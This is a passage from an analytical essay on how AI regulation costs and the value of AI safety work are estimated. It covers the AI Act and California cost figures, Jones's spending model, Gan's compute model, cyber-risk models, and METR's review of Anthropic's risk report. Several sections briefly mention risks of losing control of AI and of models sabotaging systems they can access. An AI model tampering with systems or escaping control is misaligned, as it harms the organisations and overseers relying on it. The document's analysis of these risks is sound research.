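| All 52,326 businesses, contractor rates | $929 million | $7.4 billion |

Full coverage, which assumes that all 52,326 businesses will eventually have to comply, is a useful upper limit but a poor central estimate. The duties apply only to businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk or that use automated systems for significant decisions, and many may meet neither condition. Rinehart prefers the version that combines full coverage with official wages. The Center for Data Innovation made a similarly broad assumption when it applied the high-risk rules to all AI spending.

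The contractor rates, $148 an hour for security consultants and $395 for software engineers, come from a website where people report what they charge. Few businesses would pay those rates for every hour. But the official rates are probably too low, because employers pay for benefits, equipment and office space as well as wages. In a middle case, where half of the businesses had to assess their risks and a quarter of them hired contractors at $148 an hour, the first year would cost about $249 million, which is close to the official figure.

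Rinehart's ten-year totals for the official estimates are about ten times too high, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. For example, he puts the official cost of risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to between $486 million and $765 million, even before discounting. This error matters more than the choice between official and contractor wages.

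The first-year cost of the whole package, about $3.4 billion, is also easy to misuse. Of that total, $2 billion is for cybersecurity audits and $369 million is for other updates to the privacy rules. Only the $835 million for automated decisions and some part of the $207 million for risk assessments concern AI.

### Reporting and testing of advanced models

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that its survey would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies". That is about 333 hours per company if 15 companies report, or 1,000 if five do. The bureau did not convert the hours into money.

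The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which all represent businesses, called the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours far too low. Rinehart quotes no alternative total from them, but he quotes Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, Wan's range equals 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, which is more than the bureau expected all companies together to spend on the survey.

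Even if the trade groups are right, the cost might not be large. Ten times the official hours, at the same lawyers' wage, would cost the whole industry about $5 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of one advanced model, though it excludes any losses to companies from leaks of confidential information.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of a more demanding rule. The European Parliament wanted developers of general-purpose models that year to test them, involve independent experts, document the results and run a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that was campaigning for such rules, put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, with lower percentages for larger models. Its figures come to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 computing operations and €1.4 million for one trained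 with 10^26.

The percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can use the same chips for others. For GPT-4, chips and other hardware make up €413 million of the €457 million total. If that hardware served four models, the investment per model would be about €147 million, and the cost of compliance would be 0.7% of investment instead of 0.22%.

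The staffing assumption makes more difference. The Future Society assumed that a smaller model's internal tests would take five extra people three months, and that larger models would take somewhat longer. Fifty people for a year would cost about €14.5 million at the same salaries, or 3% of the investment in GPT-4. Testing would therefore be cheap compared with building the model even if it needed far more staff than assumed. This might not be true if testing delayed a release for a long time, which the estimate leaves out.

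The Future Society had the opposite interest from the trade groups, and its memo recommends stricter rules than negotiators were then considering. It published the salaries, staff numbers and months behind its estimate. Critics can change each of these, which makes the estimate easier to test than a bare statement that 5,000 hours is too few.

### A cloud law priced at €115 billion

CCIA's European branch has since paid for a much larger cost estimate, for the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Belfer Center (2026) describes the act as an attempt to triple Europe's data-centre capacity and reduce the public sector's reliance on US technology. The act concerns sovereignty rather than safety, but the dispute over its cost raises the same questions.

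ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that the study, by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), put the cost at €115 billion over ten years, six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. The study's sponsor, CCIA Europe, counts Amazon, Google and Meta among its members, and they could lose business under the act. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) attacked the proposal on the day the proposal appeared, about four months before the study came out, so the sponsor's position can't have come from the study's results.

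The €115 billion estimate is about six times the €18 billion one, but the two must measure largely different things, because nearly all of the €115 billion comes from costs that the researchers said the Commission had left out. According to ITPro, these were €33.3 billion of direct costs to public budgets and up to €80 billion of costs to private companies. Agence Europe reports another official range, €820 million to €4.4 billion, for moving public bodies' systems over three years from 2030 and setting up a shared cloud platform.

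The private-sector costs depend on whether the Commission extends the rules to companies in sectors such as banking, energy and health. The act would allow this, but no decision has been made. ECIPE's central case assumes that the rules will cover a quarter of the cloud services those companies use. Infocom reports that ECIPE's total falls to €35.6 billion if the EU applies the rules narrowly and rises to €233 billion if it applies them broadly. These two totals differ by as much as ECIPE's central figure differs from the Commission's.

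ECIPE doesn't put a monetary value on security, resilience or independence from foreign suppliers, so the €115 billion figure can't show whether the law is worth having.

The Commission's evidence also comes from contractors with an incentive to keep it as a client. The European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026) lists among its contractors Wavestone, which had helped estimate the cost of the AI Act five years earlier. Nothing published suggests that the repeat business changed Wavestone's figures.

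### Forecasts and actual costs

Official estimates have errors too, in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 US government estimates of paperwork. The office found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. In 76 cases, the agency that made the estimate had not converted the hours into money. Agencies often relied on the judgment of their own staff, and internal reviews missed large mistakes.

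Comparing a forecast with what companies went on to spend is a stronger test than checking the estimate's methods. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, did this for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace-safety rules. Government forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three, so governments did not usually understate the cost of these rules.

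Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were more accurate than forecasts of total cost. For rules from the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies, the per-unit forecasts were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as they were too low. The total forecasts were too high mainly because the rules had less effect than officials had expected. Officials had misjudged what companies would have done without the rule, or some companies did not fully comply.

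Coverage and existing practice also drove the dispute over the AI Act, so the record of older rules is a reason to examine those two inputs before hourly wages. A rule that costs less than forecast because it changes less than forecast will probably also prevent less harm than forecast.

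## Comparing estimates of what AI safety work is worth

The harm that safety work prevents is harder to estimate than the cost of a rule, because nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen. Philanthropies and safety organisations often sponsor the estimates of prevented harm, and they gain when those estimates are high.

The most explicit estimates come from academic economists. Safety organisations have also modelled their own programmes, and several research groups have built risk models that readers can use to work out what a safeguard is worth.

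### How Jones calculates what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP society should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, thanks colleagues for comments but names no funder. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He uses the comparison to treat an AI catastrophe as a risk of death like any other, without arguing that 4% was the right amount. His main results count only people alive today.

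The model needs three main inputs:

- **The value of a life.** US agencies use about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year ($56,000). A catastrophe in ten years would cost a 40-year-old 30 years of life instead of 40, so Jones lowers the figure to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting.
- **The probability of catastrophe.** Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it.
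- **How far spending lowers it.** Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

Together, the last two inputs give the risk that remains:

remaining risk = starting risk × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − e)^(s × T)]

Here r is the share of the risk that spending can remove (0.5), e is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove (0.5), s is the share of GDP spent each year, and T is the number of years (10). Spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending twice as much lowers it only to 0.625%.

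Jones then looks for the level of spending at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar of consumption. The condition is:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With a cautious elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones suggests that at least 1.8% of GDP could be worth spending. The full model, which calculates the elasticity from the formula for remaining risk, gives 15.8% of GDP a year, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

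Halving either the starting risk or the value of a life lowers the optimal spending to 8.3%, because the optimal spending depends only on the product of the starting risk, the removable share and the value of a life. An analyst who wanted a higher figure could therefore raise whichever of the three a reviewer was least likely to question. If one year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the optimal spending would be 7.2%. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the optimal spending to 29.5%.

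Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

### An error that no sponsor explains

These estimates appear to be far too high given their inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 if a life is valued at $7.5 million. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year.

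Counting the sacrifice in all ten years divides the right-hand side of Jones's condition by ten, so the cautious 1.8% becomes about 0.2%. In the full model, at a starting risk of 1%, even the first dollar costs more than it returns, so the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's 15.8% would be right if the starting risk were 10%, and his 8.3% if it were 5%.

Heavy spending can still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The model needs the risk over ten years, and the survey questions covered longer periods, so these estimates can't be used in it directly. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

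The apparent error raises the estimate tenfold, which would suit a philanthropy that funds AI safety work, but the paper names no such funder. If one had funded the paper, a reader might easily have blamed the error on the grant.

There are no data to support the inputs for effectiveness, since nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety. According to a column in DT Next, actual spending is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, so the practical question is what the first dollars achieve. Jones's formula implies that spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove about 0.7% of the removable risk. If that spending removed more than about 1.7%, it would pay for itself even at a starting risk of 1%. This is quite possible, because the first projects funders choose may be much better than average. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

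### Paying for certainty and paying in computing power

*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that even at a 1% probability of catastrophe, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk. The model's baseline assumes AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future that people stand to lose very valuable.

But this is the value of removing the risk completely, because the calculation compares a future with the risk to one in which the payment guarantees safety. It is therefore an upper limit on what safety work could be worth. The paper calls present underinvestment in safety "colossal", but that follows only if more spending would remove a good part of the risk, which the calculation assumes.

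*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the resources used for safety in computing power instead of money. In the model, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. With that division, the modeled probability that humans lose control of AI within 18 months is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, lowers the probability to 51%. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, or roughly two months' worth.

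Gan bases the effectiveness of safety research in this model on a judgment about policy, not on research results. The AI Futures Project, which has proposed limits on the pace of AI development, supplied both the 75% and the 40% estimate of risk under a strict safety regime. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. Gan assumes that half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power. In the model, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

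Gan says that the results describe a scenario, not the probability of catastrophe. Still, a reader who checked only who paid for the paper would miss its dependence on the AI Futures Project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, discussed earlier, also starts from 75% and 40%, so if both papers find large benefits from safety measures, their findings are not independent evidence.

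Gan's result depends heavily on the starting risk. The same customer sacrifice lowers a 25% risk to about 14% and a 5% risk to 2.6%. The reduction shrinks from 24 percentage points to 2.4 at the 5% starting risk, even though safety research is just as productive. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI is complete. If the danger continues, a policy with a fixed safety share and the same cost to customers leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

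### What a safeguard is worth in a cyber risk model

Some safety organisations have evaluated their own work without estimating risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, estimated how many quality-adjusted research years training and outreach programmes, including its own, would produce per million dollars. Like other cost-effectiveness measures, this one can only rank programmes, and it leaves out how much risk the research removes.

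Risk models come closer to estimating actual harm. SaferAI, which rates AI companies, sets out a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method breaks a risk into how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. Experts estimate each part with and without AI, giving a range as well as a best guess, and a computer then combines thousands of random draws from those ranges.

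In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. Nine human experts made estimates for only one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the researchers asked language models to stand in for experts. Where they could compare the two, the human experts gave a higher total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

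The models leave out improvements in defence and the safeguards that AI companies build into their products. Both omissions raise the estimated risk, and so the apparent value of reducing it. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that determined users can still get around safeguards. The models also leave out entirely new types of attack and may understate rare, very large losses, which would lower the estimate.

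The paper's acknowledgements mention a European Union grant to one co-author but not SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, so a reader who relied on them alone would be misled about who supported the work.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put a money value on the harm. They wrote the paper in a training programme, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, and it has no funding statement. Their formula is:

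expected harm = number of attacks × probability of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, one estimate starts from 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that AI adds another 10%. If 60% of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each successful attack costs $4 million, the extra harm is $12 billion a year. Adding nine other types of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion a year for an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if anyone can use it.

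The value of a safeguard is the part of this harm that it prevents. Anterola and colleagues assume that safety filters would leave about 58% of the harm, so filters would save $28.6 billion a year. Restricting access to vetted customers would leave less than 1% and save $67.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are guesses. If filters left 90% of the harm, they would save $6.8 billion, about a quarter as much.

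The $67.9 billion is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues vary the present cost of cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, holding every other input fixed, and get results from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. One of those inputs, the 60% success rate, comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. When they instead multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%. Using that figure for the two types of attack concerned would lower the total to about $52 billion.

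Like SaferAI's models, the calculation does not account for defensive uses of AI. Most of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $43 billion.

Even so, every version of the estimate exceeds the paper's $1 billion benchmark. This comparison overstates the risk because California's law applies the $1 billion threshold to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough guide.

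Estimates of cyber damage have one advantage over estimates of extinction because events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and victims' reported losses stay flat, its builders have to explain why. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing numbers instead of words such as "significantly".

### The input that drives the differences

The estimates in the table cover different risks. Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)* concern human extinction or a similar catastrophe, Gan concerns loss of control over AI, and Anterola and colleagues concern the cost of crime.

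| Estimate | Starting risk or harm | Share removed | Benefit | Basis for the share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 1% over ten years | 33% | 0.33 points | Assumed |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, low case | 1% | 100% | 1 point | Assumed |
| Gan, high case | 75% over 18 months | 32% | 24 points | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Gan, low case | 25% over 18 months | 45% | 11 points | Fitted to a scaled-down version of that judgment |
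| Anterola and colleagues, safety filters | $67.9 billion a year | 42% | $28.6 billion a year | Assumed |

Most of the difference in benefits comes from the starting risk. Safety work removes about a third of the risk in both Jones's baseline and Gan's high case, but the benefit is 72 times larger in Gan's case because the starting risk is 75 times higher. The share of risk removed varies only about threefold across the table.

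Whether the work is worth its cost depends on both the starting risk and how much risk each dollar removes, and none of the five estimates measures the second. The similar shares in the table are therefore no evidence that a third is about right. A sponsor could influence the estimated share removed more easily than the estimated starting risk, because readers can at least compare the starting risk with surveys and forecasting panels.

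### Do safety funders inflate the benefits?

There are good reasons to suspect that funders influence the estimates. An organisation that evaluates its own programme knows which answer will help it raise money. Safety funding also depends on the belief that the risk is serious, so a researcher who concluded that it was negligible would weaken the case for their next grant. The leading groups rely on a small number of donors. FAR.AI leads a consortium on biological and related risks, in which SaferAI does the risk modelling. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

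Researchers can also shade results towards a cause when money isn't the motive. In a 2010 paper on obesity research, Mark Cope and David Allison called this "white hat bias", which means distorting information to serve ends that seem righteous. They found that most papers citing two studies of sugary drinks overstated the evidence against the drinks. Allison had received money from food and drink companies, which benefit from doubt about such evidence. His funding is a reason to check the citations, which anyone can do because the studies and the papers citing them are public.

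Estimates of what AI safety work is worth could be distorted in similar ways. Even if the original $67.9 billion estimate is not exaggerated, others could repeat it without its caveats, as they did with the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act.

The main alternative explanation is that researchers' beliefs come before their funding. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that the organisation funds such work because it thinks AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them and harm people. Researchers who share that view are more likely to apply, and those who think the risk is tiny have little reason to spend their careers on it. Safety researchers would then give high estimates in a survey even if no grant had changed anyone's mind. Neal found that forensic experts sort themselves in a similar way.

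Some evidence also fits poorly with deliberate inflation of the estimates. Anterola and colleagues could easily have produced an alarming number for the harm from biological misuse, but they declined to estimate it because they judged the data too thin. SaferAI used language models for eight of its nine estimates, even though the models gave lower figures than human experts in the one case it could check. Academic economists, not safety organisations, recommend the largest spending.

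Funding could still have a smaller or less conscious effect. Researchers can be cautious about one number and make generous assumptions about another, and belief and funding may strengthen each other. A researcher may enter the field sincerely estimating the risk at 5% and, after several years among colleagues and donors who think it is higher, come to see 10% as reasonable.

### How to separate belief from funding

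Comparing safety researchers with everyone else can't distinguish the two explanations, because safety researchers would give higher estimates under either one. A better comparison would be between funded and unfunded people who held similar beliefs before the funding.

Suppose a philanthropy scores applications out of 100 and funds those that reach 70. Every applicant estimates how much a standard safety programme would lower the risk of catastrophe, once before the philanthropy announces its decisions and again two years later. Applicants who scored 71 probably differ little from those who scored 69, except that they got the grant. If both groups start at 5 percentage points, and the funded group later says 7 while the unfunded group still says 5, receiving the grant raised the estimate by about 2 points. If both groups stay at 5 while researchers outside the field say 1, the 4-point gap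 existed before the grants were awarded.

The winners will also have spent two years studying the problem, which could change their minds for good reasons. A third group, doing the same work with money from a general science agency, would help separate the effect of studying the problem from the effect of the funder. Comparing winners with losing applicants might still miss part of the funder's effect, since the losing applicants may want to please the funder too if they hope to win the next round.

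An easier test would check whether organisations favour their own programmes. Believing that AI is dangerous gives a researcher no reason to rate one training course above a similar course elsewhere. Two organisations that run such courses could each estimate the benefits of both from the same records of costs, students and later careers. If each rates its own course at 10 research years per million dollars and the other's at 6, self-interest or pride probably explains much of the difference. If both organisations rate both courses at 10 and outsiders rate them at 3, the disagreement is between the field and its critics, and could come from shared belief or from a shared interest in funding. Only the comparison of grant applicants could help to tell which.

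Grantmakers probably already have most of the records needed for that comparison, including applications, scores and decisions. They would have to add one question to the application form and later ask it again of both funded and rejected applicants.

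## Reviewing a developer's estimate of its own risk

A developer that assesses the danger of its own models controls the whole analysis, whereas a philanthropy that funds safety research usually leaves it to someone else. A few developers have let outsiders check their reasoning, and one of these checks is detailed enough to follow from beginning to end.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. One comes from AI models that automate research and development, because very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries or give models with dangerous goals the technology to act on them. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

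### How Anthropic reached "very low"

The argument has four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that can't automate AI research can't automate dangerous research elsewhere either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

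Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence on what the model could do.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from a public software-engineering test | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out entry-level ability |
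| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Fairly steady, with low confidence |

Anthropic's two internal test sets could no longer support the first step. The first set had become too easy, and on the second, Opus 4.6 scored above the limit Anthropic had set for ruling out entry-level ability. That score doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 equals a junior researcher, because the tasks are scaled-down and the limit was one designer's judgment. But it left Anthropic relying mainly on the survey. Anthropic published the score beside the limit and acknowledged that concrete tests were making its case harder to demonstrate.

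### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

Suppose all 16 people privately put the chance at 30%. Each would tick the lowest box, and Anthropic could truthfully report that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though few people would call a 30% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in a percentage.

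Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its survey summary that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

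Questioning only the people who gave high answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of the 16 think the model meets the threshold, 12 think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer high, three of them by mistake. Follow-up corrects those three but misses the one person who answered low by mistake, so three high answers remain when there should be four. METR saw only summaries of the real conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

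The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. Its title named the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to that decision. The table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". When Anthropic reported the result, it left out "modest" before "improvements", which made the finding sound broader than it was.

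METR treated the sample size as a minor problem. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had answered no, up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would lower that figure, but it would still collect opinions about the model rather than measure what it can do. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity cast doubt on how well people judge such effects. Anthropic's respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%.

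### A right answer with a weak argument

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, in the months of public use since its release, that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
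|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR's doubt about the second claim would remain even if the survey had been perfect, because a model could write all the code and run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. METR also thought AI research was probably a fair proxy for other fields, but that Anthropic should have argued for this, for example by comparing models' performance with that of experts in each field.

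METR did not label any of the problems "critical", its term for a fault serious enough to change the conclusion. But it explains that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had fallen short. The lack of critical labels is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the labels depend on what METR knew from elsewhere as well as on the quality of Anthropic's argument.

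A conclusion is biased if it would have come out differently under another sponsor. A weak argument fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If a developer polls its engineers and reports that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, and an outside laboratory then tests the filter and also finds 95%, the developer's figure was right even though the poll was poor evidence for it. A reader who detects bias should adjust the estimate, but one who detects only a weak argument should look for better evidence, as METR did, because adjusting the estimate could make a correct figure wrong.

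Some features of the argument look like bias. The survey's wording, the one-sided follow-up, the miscounted answer and the missing word "modest" all made the model seem less capable or the finding more certain. Careless errors would be more likely to go in both directions. However, METR was checking whether reassurance was justified, so it was more likely to find faults of this kind. Anthropic also left out evidence that would have helped its case, which a company that cared only about looking safe would have had good reason to publish. It privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk.

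METR also had the benefit of hindsight. It finished its review in late April, after months of public use that Anthropic could not have observed when it released the model. METR's agreement is therefore evidence that the rating was right, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

If a widely used model could automate whole fields of research, some of its users would probably notice within months. The lack of alarming reports is therefore better evidence here than ten years without an epidemic would be about a 1% annual risk of one.

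### The terms of the review

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers about any removals, but Anthropic removed nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication, a power METR wants to end.

The veto did not keep a critical review from appearing, but nobody can tell whether METR softened anything because of it. Anthropic weakened the veto by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so outsiders would have known to ask why if none had appeared.

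Anthropic also had time to respond. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and completed two versions of its review on 27 April. The original version assesses the risk report as it then stood. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted answer and restore the word "modest", so it drops both criticisms and finds no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original. Someone who read only the updated version could miss that Anthropic's published summary had been inaccurate.

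The review covered one part of a roughly 100-page report. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later found a much larger error.

### The "societal cost-benefit test"

METR's review also did not cover the report's broadest claim, that Anthropic's continued development and release of AI models pass "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic does not express the costs or benefits in money, so the claim is a judgment rather than a cost-benefit analysis in the usual sense.

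Anthropic lists three kinds of benefit: extra effort on useful applications such as medical research, safety methods that other companies can adopt, and information about AI for governments and the public. It counts only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is cautious because this leaves out most of the good that AI might do. A few items come with numbers, such as discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits and more than 10,000 scientists using its research tools over 28 days. These numbers measure activity, so a reader would still need to know what that activity was worth.

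Anthropic counts the four catastrophic risks as harms in this test and rates them between "very low" and "low". It also acknowledges that its models may help rivals progress faster, since rivals can copy the models' outputs, learn from leaks or attract investment by pointing to Anthropic's success. Anthropic says this effect is hard to quantify, is unsure whether faster progress does good or harm, and reaches its conclusion without estimating the effect. The test excludes everyday harms such as fraud and lost jobs.

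A rating in words leaves the cost almost open. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The expected cost of adding to the annual risk of a disaster that size would be:

- $1.6 billion a year for an extra 0.01 percentage points
- $16 billion a year for an extra 0.1 points
- $160 billion a year for an extra 1 point

Either of the first two could be called "very low", but the second needs ten times the benefits to justify it. Other developers are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers, and all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would accept. Many of the policies rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

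Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, gave some numbers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes its estimate for new kinds of biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than past ones. For each group with enough resources, Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per decade for each group, and the high ones give 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, a 400-fold difference, which is what about ten such groups would produce. Thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, and can say which ones because Anthropic published them.

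The choice of comparison matters as much as the missing numbers. Anthropic compares its present course with a future in which it is no longer a leading AI company and has lost the chance to do good in these ways. It could instead have compared its present course with staying near the front but releasing models more slowly. Suppose the present course brings benefits of 10 and costs of 4, in any unit, a slower one brings benefits of 9 and costs of 2, and giving up its leading position brings neither. The present course then has a net benefit of 6, which is better than giving up that position but worse than the slower course's 7.

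A developer can also make its risk look small by measuring it against its rivals'. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them changes little, so each company can say it adds almost no risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic avoids the worst of this problem by also rating the risk if every developer behaved as it does.

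Anthropic was the only judge of whether it passed its own test. By August it had raised some of its risk ratings, and it again concluded that it passed. Thezvi sees arguments on both sides but writes that the company obviously can't be objective about this. Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion because the benefits exceed the costs by a wide margin. But the February report doesn't give the margin, so a reader can't tell how far the ratings would have to rise before Anthropic failed.

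### Other reviews and other developers

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage, the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen an unredacted copy, found that the evidence was generally represented clearly but that more analysis would help in some places. METR (2026) again published two versions of its review, one for the report of 11 February and one for the revised text of 3 March. METR therefore reached different verdicts on two arguments about the same model, which suggests that it was judging the arguments and not just the company.

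These reviews grew out of a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. The outside reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a developer determined to mislead them could probably have done so.

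SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, has tested OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its stated policy differs from the terms of METR's review of automated research, and the table compares the two.

| Question | METR's review | SecureBio's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer pay? | No | Sometimes, to cover costs, but never depending on the result |
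| What can the developer remove? | Sensitive information | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings |
| Can the developer stop publication? | Yes, though Anthropic did not | SecureBio decides whether to publish its own report |

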